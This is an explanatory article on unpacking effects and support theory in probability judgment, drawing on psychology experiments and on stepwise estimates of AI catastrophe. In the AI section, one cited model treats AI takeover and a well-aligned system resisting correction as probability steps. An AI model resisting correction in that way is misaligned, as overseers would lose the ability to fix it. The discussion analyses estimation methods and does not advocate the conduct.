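# Unpacking effects and probability compression in judgments of multi-step events

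## Splitting an event into steps

A person can estimate the probability of an event as a whole, or break it into parts, judge each part and combine the results. The two methods often give different answers. One cause is unpacking, replacing a general description of an event with a list of its parts, which can raise or lower the judged probability of the whole. Another is compression, the tendency of probability judgments to shift away from 0 and 1 toward a middle value. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly with everyday or medical questions, and both are relevant to any estimate that depends on a long chain of uncertain steps.

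A homeowner wants a new kitchen by Christmas. When a friend asks how likely that is, she says 60%. This is a direct estimate, a single probability for the whole event. The friend then asks about each step. She gives an 80% chance that the cabinets will arrive by the middle of November. If they do, she gives a 70% chance that the fitter will start in the week he promised. If both of those go well, she gives a 75% chance that the work will take no more than four weeks. Multiplying the three gives 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42. This is a stepwise estimate, in which she judges each step given the earlier ones and multiplies the results. If the kitchen will be ready if and only if all three steps go right, both estimates are of the same probability and should be equal.

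### The rules

An event that happens only if all of its parts happen is a conjunction. For three parts the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* defines P(B given A) as P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two steps, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying that rule again, with "A and B" as the first step, gives the rule for three. The steps need not be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes when applying the rule to AI catastrophe.

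Each step's probability has to be estimated given that all the earlier steps went as planned. The homeowner thinks the fitter has only a 20% chance of starting on time if the cabinets are late, so his overall chance is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 60%. Suppose she also gives the four-week job a 60% chance overall, before knowing how the earlier steps went. Multiplying these overall chances would give 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60, about 29%, although her beliefs imply 42% when combined correctly. Conditioning every later step on the first one alone is not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns of this for three quantities that are all conditional on the same catastrophe, since multiplying them is correct only if they are independent once the catastrophe has happened.

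The complement of an event is that the event does not happen, and its probability is 1 minus the event's probability. If the chance of having the kitchen by Christmas is 42%, the chance of not having it is 58%. Under the sum rule, when cases cannot happen together, the chance that one of them happens is the sum of their chances. The kitchen can miss the deadline because the cabinets are late (20%), because they come on time but the fitter does not (0.80 × 0.30 = 24%), or because both come on time but the work takes too long (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 14%). These chances also add up to 58%. A disjunction is an event that happens if at least one of its parts happens, so here success is a conjunction and its complement is a disjunction. If cases overlap, adding their chances counts the overlap twice and makes the total too high.

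Percentages hide large differences near the ends of the scale. A machine that works 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that works 99.9% of the time, though the two figures are less than a point apart. Log odds spread these regions out. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. Three conversions:

- 50% has odds of 0.50/0.50 = 1, and log odds of 0.
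- 90% has odds of 0.90/0.10 = 9, and log odds of about 2.20.
- 1% has odds of 0.01/0.99, about 0.0101, and log odds of about −4.60.

The log odds of an event and its complement differ only in sign, so 1% has log odds of −4.60 and 99% has +4.60. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log odds, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. People perceive proportions in a similarly uneven way. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, people find 0.99 and 1 easier to tell apart than 0.50 and 0.51.

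### Coherence and accuracy

The homeowner's estimates are incoherent, meaning that together they violate the rules of probability. To make them coherent, she has to change at least one, but the rules do not determine which. She could lower her direct estimate to 42%, or keep it at 60% and raise the steps to 90%, 85% and 78%, whose product is very nearly 60%. She could do either without learning anything about cabinets or fitters.

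Estimates are accurate when they match the world. Checking this for probabilities usually takes many cases. If people give each of fifty kitchens a 60% chance of being ready in time, about thirty should be. Psychologists call this kind of match calibration, and *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* treats it and coherence as separate qualities of a person's judgments. Someone who believes that every fair coin lands heads 70% of the time and tails 30% is coherent but wrong. The homeowner may be good at judging how building work turns out but poor at judging its stages, in which case her direct estimate is better even though it doesn't match the product of her estimates for the stages.

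A gap between a direct and a stepwise estimate is evidence of an error, but it doesn't show where the error is. The extra work behind the stepwise estimate is not a good reason to trust it, nor is an odd-looking product a good reason to trust the direct estimate instead. Researchers can settle the matter with a record of outcomes, or with a case in which the experimenter knows the right answer, but neither is available for an event that has never happened.

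### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from early 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that stepwise estimates are easy to abuse, because multiplying the probabilities of enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

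One of the charge's three parts is a failure to update on the earlier steps. To judge the fifth stage, Silver had to imagine that Trump had already won the first four and ask what he would then believe about Trump. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver kept his August opinion instead. Knowing the rule only partly protects against this mistake, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they watch it happen. A commenter under a repost of the essay gave an example from cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. If a body did stay safely frozen for as long as it had to, against long odds, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps easier.

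People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and each middling estimate shrinks the product further. A judge who never goes above 80% can give a ten-step event no more than 11%, however likely each step is. Yudkowsky estimated that to match the market in March 2016, a forecaster needed to give roughly 90% to one of Trump's last two stages and 80% to the other. Readers who had learned to fear overconfidence would have been reluctant to go that high. A motivated sceptic can also lower the overall probability by adding more stages.

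The remaining part is neglecting other routes to the outcome. Suppose that if the cabinets are late, the homeowner can buy the showroom's display set, and her Christmas plans would then still work out 30% of the time. By the sum rule, this adds 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percentage points, to her 42%. Yudkowsky thought this fault played little part in Silver's forecast, but a later wiki entry, *multiple stage fallacy*, gives an example of it from the forecast. Trump gathered enough delegates in the fifth stage, so the convention fight Silver listed as the sixth never took place.

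The Silver case is weak evidence because it is a single event, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky grants that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Replacing the last two 50% estimates with 90% and 80% raises the total only to 4.5%. The March market prices also reflected everything traders had learned since the summer, including how Trump had won, which Silver could not have known when he made his conditional judgments.

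Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's stepwise estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman replied point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Each of his probabilities assumed that every earlier step in the list had succeeded, as a footnote had explained. He knew of no other route likely enough to include, since he gave physical revival without scanning the brain less than a 0.1% chance. He agreed that it is hard to adjust fully to an imagined surprise, and considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also agreed that middling probabilities need deliberate handling. In his first version, the many catch-all categories for "other" failures had added up to a 75% chance of failure.

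Kaufman illustrated the problem with a person who gives 50% to "we go to war", 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Those numbers are consistent only if the two wars always happen together. Naming particular cases can lead people to assign them more total probability than they gave the general description, as in this example. This effect is central to support theory, the psychological account of unpacking. In a later version of his model, Kaufman dropped the steps he thought very likely to succeed and removed most of the probability he had given to "other" failures. According to Kaufman, Yudkowsky still regarded the model as an "unpacking" trick.

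Kaufman defended the method in general by pointing to businesses that estimate the share of people who complete each step of a sale to predict how many will buy. He said this works much better than guessing the final figure directly, but offered no data. These businesses can count how many customers complete each step, which makes sales a more favourable case for the method than reviving people who have been frozen.

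Everyone in this exchange accepts the multiplication rule. If the conditional probabilities are right and the event is the conjunction of the steps, the product is right, however many steps there are. The disagreement is about the probabilities people assign to the steps. Whether someone has updated properly on the earlier steps, or has missed another route to the event, depends on the particular argument and its subject. But people also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and their judgments shift when they split an event. Experiments can measure both of these general habits, and the discussion from here on focuses on them.

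### Stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

The question matters for AI because published estimates of catastrophe often multiply the probabilities of several steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same method to estimate the chance of AI that transforms the economy in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023). They asked whether their framework was "a trick" and conceded that multiplying many uncertain factors nearly guarantees a small answer. The two main pitfalls they named were overlooking routes to the outcome and using unconditional probabilities. They did not include the tendency to choose middling probabilities among these.

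A more recent example comes from a blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The blogger gave a 90% chance that superintelligent agents will be built, 30% that ordinary training will fail to make them safe, 30% that better methods will also fail, 40% that near-disasters will fail to bring about a shutdown, and 80% that such systems could defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky's charge is often made, said this estimate had all three faults. The blogger had already replied that every number was conditional on the earlier ones, and that people also err the other way by forgetting to multiply. This did not persuade Harms, who objected above all to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, which he thinks is how middling numbers get into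 such estimates.

Harms's counterexample splits survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Suppose a cautious judge, knowing little about any particular year, gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of a hundred years of superintelligent AI. The chance of surviving them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Caution lowered the blogger's estimate of catastrophe, but it raises this one because the judge applies it to the chance of survival. A forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes a related error in adding probabilities. If twenty separate routes to disaster each have a true chance of 1%, they add up to 20%, but a judge who gives each 3%, which still sounds modest, arrives at 60%.

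Some models mix products and sums. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that it is badly aligned with human interests, and p₄ that a well-aligned system resists correction. The two products describe cases that cannot happen together, so we add them. If every probability is 50%, the total is 12.5% plus 6.25%, or 18.75%. Leaving out the second case would reduce the total by a third.

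*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) starts from four ways humanity might be safe: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, society halts it, the systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Doom requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. It rises to 66% if each chance is 10%, and falls to 0.01% if each is 90%.

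In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung observes that a list of routes to destruction may miss some, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, while a list of routes to survival may also miss some and so gives an upper bound. These bounds hold only if the judge gets the listed probabilities right. Dung suggests using both approaches and comparing the results. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would have to be flawed, though the comparison alone would not show which.

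## Causes of death: listing the parts raises a judgment

*Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, reports the best-known experiment on unpacking. One group estimated the probability that a death in the United States is from natural causes, and gave 58% on average. Other participants gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and "other natural causes" 33%. Every natural death belongs to exactly one of these three categories, so their probabilities should add up to 58%, but they add up to 73%.

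Subadditivity is judging a whole to be less likely than the sum of its separately judged, non-overlapping parts. In the experiment, different people judged the whole and its parts, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. In Kaufman's example about war with Russia and China, a single forecaster makes much the same mistake. Roughly nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so the estimate for the whole and the sum of the parts were both too low, but the sum was closer.

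In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had found a similar effect with cars. They showed people a fault tree, a branching chart of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. When the researchers left some branches off the chart, people should have added all of the probability of those branches to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it.

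Tversky and Koehler tested whether people give high estimates because they read a hint into the question. A researcher who asks about cancer, for example, might seem to think that it is a common cause of death. In their test, each participant took the last digit of his or her own phone number and estimated the percentage of couples with exactly that many children. A phone number carries no information about family sizes, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

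### Support theory

In probability theory, numbers belong to events, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions instead. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The evidence can be hard data, such as a homicide rate. It can also be an impression, and Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the example of how closely a student called Jim resembles the stereotype of an engineer. When exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

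P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Only the ratio of the two supports matters, so the units are arbitrary. If A has support of 4 and B has support of 6, a person judges A to be 40% likely.

The theory's main assumption is that a list of parts has at least as much support as a general description of the same event. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai describe two mechanisms that the theory's proponents have suggested. A list can remind people of possibilities they would have missed, and it can draw more attention to ones they already had in mind. The judged probability of an event can therefore change even though the event stays the same. Suppose A has a support of 4 and its alternative, B, has a support of 6, so the judged probability of A is 4/10, or 40%. If unpacking A raises its support to 5, that probability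 rises to 5/11, or 45%. If B is unpacked instead and its support rises to 8, the judged probability of A falls to 4/12, or 33%.

Two-way judgments, in which people weigh one possibility against its complement, should still add up to 100%. Whichever of the two the question is about, the person compares the same pair of supports:

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)) = 1

This holds only if the descriptions stay the same. If a person judges "natural causes" against "unnatural causes" and then judges a long list of accidents and crimes against "natural causes", the support for unnatural causes has changed between the questions.

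With three or more possibilities, the total can exceed 100% because people lump together all the possibilities a question does not name. Suppose A, B and C each have support of 3 when people consider them separately. If "not A" has support of only 4, because people don't think through B and C one at a time, the judged probability of A is 3/(3+4), or 43%. The same applies to B and C, so the total is 129%. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that simple favouritism toward the named possibility can't explain this, because it would also push the total above 100% when there are only two possibilities, and in most experiments that total is close to 100%.

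Tversky and Koehler originally assumed that the support for a list equals the sum of the supports its parts have when people judge them separately. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997. For causes of death, their version is:

s(natural causes) ≤ s(heart disease, cancer or other natural causes) ≤ s(heart disease) + s(cancer) + s(other natural causes)

Under the revised theory, support can rise when one question names the parts, and it can rise again when each part is judged in its own question. The causes-of-death experiment compares a single question that doesn't name the parts with separate questions about each part, so it cannot distinguish between the two increases.

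Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the effect of naming the parts within one question, using a short story about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability "that the trial will not result in a guilty verdict". The other group's question named the two ways this could happen, an acquittal or a hung jury. Hadjichristidis and colleagues report that the median answer was higher when the question mentioned a hung jury, a possibility that readers of the shorter version may have forgotten.

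In *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, the cognitive scientist Louis Narens calls subadditivity large and robust when people judge the parts separately, but says that support for an effect of the list alone is much weaker. Later researchers found lists that lower a judgment.

Subadditivity also varies with the evidence. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that certain students were each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course each student had taken. The participants judged the probability of each major in separate questions, mixed with questions about other students. All but seven participants gave probabilities that totaled more than 100%.

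The totals were higher when the course was typical of social science than when it was atypical. A separate group had rated how closely the courses were related to each of the four majors, on a scale from 0 to 10. Statistics scored between 6.2 and 8.7, and modern physics between 1.6 and 2.5. The student has exactly one major, so a course that fits all four cannot make every one of them more probable. Koehler and colleagues call the rise in the totals after a typical course the enhancement effect.

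They suggest that when there is strong evidence for the possibility in question, people spend less effort on thinking through the alternatives. In their model, the alternatives to A keep only a fraction w of the support they would have separately, and w shrinks as the support for A grows:

w = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive constant. If b is 0.1 and four majors each have support of 1, then w is 0.9 and the judged probability of each major is 1/(1 + 0.9 × 3), or 27%. The four judgments add up to 108%. If the support for each rises to 4, w falls to 0.6, the judged probability of each rises to 4/(4 + 0.6 × 12), or 36%, and the total is 143%. If w stayed the same, multiplying every support by four would not change the judgments.

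### Doctors, lawyers and search planners

Tversky and Koehler also tested physicians at Stanford. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) probably describes the same experiment. The researchers gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a 22-year-old actress with pain in her lower right abdomen, whose last period had been four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

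With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. With the long list, they gave the three added diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%. Their estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors all knew that their answers had to add up to 100%, so the extra 19 percentage points had to come from the two diagnoses on both lists.

An incomplete memory could explain that result, since a doctor may not think of a kidney infection until someone mentions it. It is a less likely explanation for another of the experiments. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes, and the average answers were:

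- dying during this hospital stay: 14%
- surviving the stay but dying within a year: 26%
- living for more than one year but less than ten: 55%
- surviving for more than ten years: 69%

These averages add up to 164%, and all four were above the frequencies in the medical literature. The outcomes are stretches of a single timeline, and a physician is unlikely to forget that a patient can live for five more years. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging the other outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to attention, because each question focuses it on one stretch of time rather than the others. Unlike in the causes-of-death experiment, judging the parts separately made the total less accurate.

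The researchers then gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto but listed only two possible outcomes. Half the students put the patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and the other half put his chance of dying during it at 21%. These add up to 99%, which is consistent with what support theory predicts when there are only two possible outcomes.

Unpacking can affect decisions too. In a further experiment, 148 Toronto students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. Some students' case notes ended with a statement that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". In the other students' notes, the same sentence also listed four more serious conditions, including bleeding around the brain. The medical facts were identical, but 32% of the students who read the longer sentence recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read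 the shorter one.

Lawyers show a more extreme pattern. In November 1997 researchers surveyed 200 practising attorneys about Paula Jones's sexual harassment case against President Clinton, and each attorney judged the chance of one possible outcome. Narens reports a median of 20% for a decision by a judge or jury and 75% for any other ending, a sensible total of 95%. But the attorneys who judged particular other endings gave 85% to a settlement, 25% to a dismissal, 19% to Jones withdrawing the claim and 0% to Congress granting Clinton immunity. These add up to 129%, and the figure for a settlement alone is higher than the 75% for the whole category that includes it.

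Professional options traders judged how likely Microsoft's share price was to close within various ranges on a future date. When the researchers divided the possible prices into four ranges, the traders' probabilities typically added up to about 150%. With two ranges, they added up to about 98%.

Most of these experiments compare judgments from different people, but in *Cognition in the woods* (2012), Kenneth Hill compared the same people's judgments before and after unpacking. The participants were search and rescue workers trained to plan searches for lost people. Planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments, and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each segment and the probability that the person is outside the area. If they underestimate that second probability, they may search the wrong place for too long.

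Hill interviewed 32 planners, all men, at a search and rescue conference. They had taken part in an average of about 76 incidents each. He showed them a map of a forest where a deer hunter had gone missing, and they judged how likely the hunter was to be inside or outside the search area. Half of them then judged how likely he was to be in each of five segments of the area. The other half judged how likely he was to have left it by each of five routes. Finally, everyone judged again how likely he was to be inside or outside the area.

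Planners who had considered the five routes raised their estimated probability that the hunter was outside, from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered the five segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of those 11 were in the more experienced half of the sample, so there is no sign that experience protects against the effect.

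Considering a list changed the planners' direct estimates a little, but adding up their separate answers would have changed the result far more. Planners who had first given the hunter a 19% chance of being outside the area gave the five routes out of it a total of 72%. The estimates for the five segments totalled 107%. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than they had given the whole. Afterwards, most returned to something close to their original estimate of the whole.

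Hill suggests that planners might consider the routes out of the area before dividing up the area itself, or that half the team could do each. But he warns that this change could make a team abandon the right area too soon. The hunter was fictional and the problem had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether 19% or 22% was the better estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail instead of weighing one named disease against everything else.

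### From lists to chains

Tversky and Koehler's experiments were about events that can happen in several ways. A stepwise estimate is about an event that needs several things to happen, but failure can happen in several ways. The homeowner's kitchen can miss its Christmas deadline at any of the three steps, so a friend who lists the steps to success also gives her a list of ways to fail. If this unpacks failure, support theory implies that her estimate of success should go down.

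Suppose "the kitchen is ready by Christmas" has support of 2 and "it isn't" has support of 6. Her direct estimate is 2/8, or 25%. The friend then names the three ways to fail, each with support of 3, without telling her anything new about the cabinets or fitters. If the supports add up, as in the 1994 version of the theory, failure now has support of 9 and her estimate falls to 2/11, or 18%. Under the 1997 revision, the list's support is between 6 and 9, so her estimate is between 18% and 25%.

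This could explain why someone who has just read a list of obstacles becomes more pessimistic about the whole. It is a much weaker explanation of low stepwise estimates, because a person making one judges success against failure separately at each step and never weighs success against all three failures together.

The theory also doesn't determine the product. If the support for each step's failure stays at 3 and the support for its success is also 3, she gives every step 50%, and the product is 12.5%. If the support for each success is 9 instead, she gives every step 75%, and the product is 42%. The product can therefore be below or above her direct estimate of 25%. This is because support theory has no rule for deriving the support for "the kitchen is ready by Christmas" from the support for "the fitter starts on time", or the reverse.

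Unpacking might even push a stepwise estimate up. The fitter can be late because he is ill, because his van breaks down or because another job overruns. A question about whether he will start on time lumps these reasons together. Suppose she assigns support of 3 to his starting on time, and would assign 1 to each of the three reasons for lateness if she considered them separately. If she assigns only 2 to the lumped description "he is late", she gives him a 60% chance of starting on time instead of 50%. The same error at all three steps would raise the product from 12.5% to 21.6%. Whether this happens depends on how much detail each question includes about success and about failure.

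The heart attack case is closer to a chain than any of the other experiments, although Redelmeier and colleagues did not present it as one. To live for more than ten years, the patient must leave hospital alive, survive the first year, and then survive the next nine. Each of the other three outcomes is a failure at one of these steps. The average estimates for those outcomes were 14%, 26% and 55%, which add up to 95% and leave only 5% for living beyond ten years. Physicians who judged that outcome directly gave it an average of 69%. All four averages were above the published frequencies, so the true figure for living beyond ten years was between 5% and 69%.

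So adding up separately judged failures can make success look far too unlikely. But no physician in the study answered a conditional question, such as how likely the patient is to survive a year if he leaves hospital alive. The Toronto students' answers suggest that, for such a question, the judged probabilities of living and dying would add up to about 100%. Those probabilities could still be inaccurate, but the excess in the four-outcome totals would not carry over to the product of the conditional probabilities.

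A forecaster who wants to compare a direct estimate with a stepwise one should still write down the direct estimate before she lists the steps. If she lists the steps first, she may unpack failure before she makes her direct estimate. In the kitchen example, that would lower the direct estimate from 25% toward 18%, and if the product of the step probabilities were also 18%, the two methods would seem to agree. The problem may be small in practice, since Hill's planners changed their overall estimates by only a few points after considering a list.

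There is little direct evidence about splitting an "and" event into its steps. The causes of death, diagnoses, lawsuit endings and places where a hunter might be are all alternatives rather than steps that must all happen. In a 2003 experiment by Leaf Van Boven and Nicholas Epley, people wanted to punish an oil refinery more harshly for pollution when the description of the harm named asthma, lung cancer and throat cancer along with "all varieties of respiratory diseases" than when it mentioned only the general category. This shows that a list can make harm seem worse, but the participants were not judging a probability, and the diseases were not steps that all had to happen. A list of steps also spells out how an event could come about, and people often overestimate the probability of such sequences when they judge them as wholes.

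To test the inference directly, researchers could question three groups of people about an event with a known outcome. The first group would estimate the event's probability from a general description, and the second from the same description plus a list of the points at which the event could fail. The third would estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and the researchers would multiply these estimates. Any drop from the first group's estimate to the second's would measure unpacking. Any further drop to the third group's product would need another explanation, such as reluctance to give even a very likely step a probability near 100%.

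## Unlikely examples: listing the parts lowers a judgment

The causes-of-death question gives a different result when the list names less obvious causes. In 1999, psychologists Constantinos Hadjichristidis, Steven Sloman and their colleagues asked some students for the probability of "death from a natural cause" and others for the probability of "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the students gave the longer one a lower probability.

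People here judge the whole to be more likely than its parts taken together, which is a form of superadditivity, the reverse of subadditivity. Even the revised version of support theory rules out this result in this case, because it assumes that a list never has less support than a general description of the same event.

### Tarantulas, horses and cirrhosis

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested whether the choice of examples explains the fall. Their 162 participants were first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina, and each judged eight events. One was about Sarah, a happy, energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Depending on the version, students judged how likely she was to hate "some types of pets", "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses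 or some other types of pets". In every version the alternative was that she loved all pets, so all three described the same event.

A tarantula is an odd pet, but it is a typical pet for a child to hate. In this research an example counts as typical if it fits the event as a whole. The students rated the examples for this afterwards, and the researchers dropped one of the eight events because its ratings came out the wrong way round. The average judgments for the other seven were:

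- no examples: 56.2%
- typical examples: 57.3%
- atypical examples: 44.6%

Two more groups spent a minute memorising a list of words that included either the typical or the atypical examples, and then judged the general description. They gave 55.1% and 55.0%. Memorising atypical rather than typical examples made no difference, so the example apparently has to be part of the question. However, the study used only seven events, a small sample. When the researchers tested whether the results would hold for other events as well as for other students, the fall after atypical examples was still statistically significant, but the interaction between typicality and the way of presenting the examples was not.

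Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Listing typical examples had no effect, so people thought a businessman was as likely to do business with "England, France, or some other European country" as with "a European country". But listing atypical examples lowered the judgment. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" was less likely than death from "a disease".

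Sloman and colleagues also found that an atypical example can raise a judgment if there is strong evidence for it. Time estimates can shift similarly. According to Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, naming some components of a complex task can lengthen people's estimates, shorten them or leave them unchanged, depending on how typical the components are and when they come in the task. Unusual components that take a long time lengthen the estimate. A homeowner who asks a fitter when her kitchen will be ready may therefore get a longer estimate if she mentions replastering than if she mentions fitting the door handles.

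### Similar and varied examples

The examples also affect each other. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked Italians how likely a businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". A second group's list named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. The researchers used other students' ratings from pilot studies to match the two lists for typicality and probability. The only intended difference was that the first three cities are all in Eastern Europe.

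In each of three experiments, judgments were 5 to 6 percentage points higher after varied examples than after similar ones. That difference is about half the size of the drop after atypical examples in the 2001 research. Only the first experiment, with 86 participants, included a group who saw no examples, and that group's average fell between the other two. So varied examples may raise judgments, similar ones may lower them, or both.

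People who read about three Eastern European cities may take the question to be about Eastern Europe. To check this, the researchers asked 102 people whether particular facts, such as a holiday in Denmark, would make a prediction about "some other European country" come true. The answers showed that the similar examples had narrowed the meaning for three of the twelve events, but the difference in probability was no smaller for the other nine.

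They then used an event that participants could not misread. They told participants that a person had bought every ticket numbered above 50 in a 100-ticket lottery, and asked how probable it was that this person would win with ticket 70, 72, 74 or any of the others. The correct answer is 50% whichever tickets the question names. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating was 3.68 for this list and 3.98 when the question named tickets 57, 74 and 89.

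### Freezing points

Superadditivity can also appear without a list. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which separate judgments of all the possibilities add up to less than 100%. For example, people judged the probability that gasoline has a higher freezing point than alcohol, or the probability that alcohol has the higher one. The freezing points differ, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the judgments added up to less.

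Macchi and colleagues explain this by proposing that people judge the possibility they are asked about by the evidence they gather for it. Most people know almost nothing about either freezing point, so neither statement seems to have much in its favour. Someone might give 40% to each, for a total of 80%. Obscure subjects therefore seem to be an exception to support theory's rule that judgments of two such possibilities add up to 100%.

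That exception could matter for stepwise estimates, where steps are often obscure. Suppose a judge has no idea whether any of three steps will succeed, and gives each a 40% chance because she can think of little in its favour. The product is 6.4%. If she had judged the chance of failure in the same way, she would have given 40% again, which implies a 60% chance of success. Averaging the two estimates would put each step at 50% and the product at 12.5%. Asking half of a group for the chance that a step succeeds, and the other half for the chance that it fails, would reveal the problem.

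### Why an example can lower a judgment

Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people read category names narrowly. When people are asked about death from "a disease", they think of a few typical diseases, perhaps cancer and heart disease, and judge how likely those are. If the question names cancer and heart disease, they think of the same diseases and give the same answer. But if it names pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, they think of those instead of the typical ones, even though the question still includes the typical ones under "any other disease".

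In support theory, suppose the typical diseases have support of 6 and the alternative also has 6, so the judged probability is 50%. If weaker examples replace the typical ones and lower their support to 4, the judged probability falls to 4/10, or 40%. If people added the weaker examples instead, support would rise, say to 7, and the judged probability would rise to 7/13, or 54%. The account also explains why an atypical example with strong evidence raises the judgment, because it replaces something weaker.

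Averaging the support for each part would have much the same result. In another experiment by Rottenstreich and two colleagues, people read about Linda, an outspoken, socially conscious single woman. "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", though the second is true whenever the first is. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people add up support when they think about frequencies, as they might with the verdicts in a trial, but average it when they judge by resemblance.

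Other psychologists argue that a list reminds people of members of a category that they would otherwise miss because they run out of time or working memory. On this account, a list raises a judgment when it supplies something people would have forgotten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A typical list may therefore have little effect, and an atypical one can raise a judgment but not lower it. The results with memorised word lists are also hard for this account to explain, because the lists made the examples easy to recall without changing anyone's judgment. Accounts based on random noise in people's judgments don't predict that an atypical list will lower them either.

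Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose a mechanism that can produce both a rise and a fall. In their model a person considers one possibility at a time, and her judged probability for a category is the share of her thoughts that belong to it. The next candidate comes to mind at random. She moves on to it with probability

min(1, p(candidate) / p(current))

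where p is how probable each one seems given the facts. She therefore always moves to a likelier possibility and sometimes stays put rather than move to a less likely one. This is a standard statistical technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. If she went on for long enough, the shares would match the true probabilities, but people stop early, and where they started still matters.

A person is asked how likely it is that a stomach or bowel disease is causing a patient's fever, nausea and fatigue. If the question names stomach flu, she starts there. If stomach flu has a probability of 40% and the next candidate, a common cold, has 10%, she moves to the cold only a quarter of the time and otherwise counts stomach flu again. If the question instead names stomach cancer, with a probability of 2%, she moves to the cold at once and goes on to consider other diseases outside the category. If the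 question names no examples, she starts from a possibility drawn at random, with more common diseases more likely to come up, and may miss some of the strong candidates. The model therefore predicts that the judged probability will rise after typical examples and fall after atypical ones, and both effects should shrink as people take longer.

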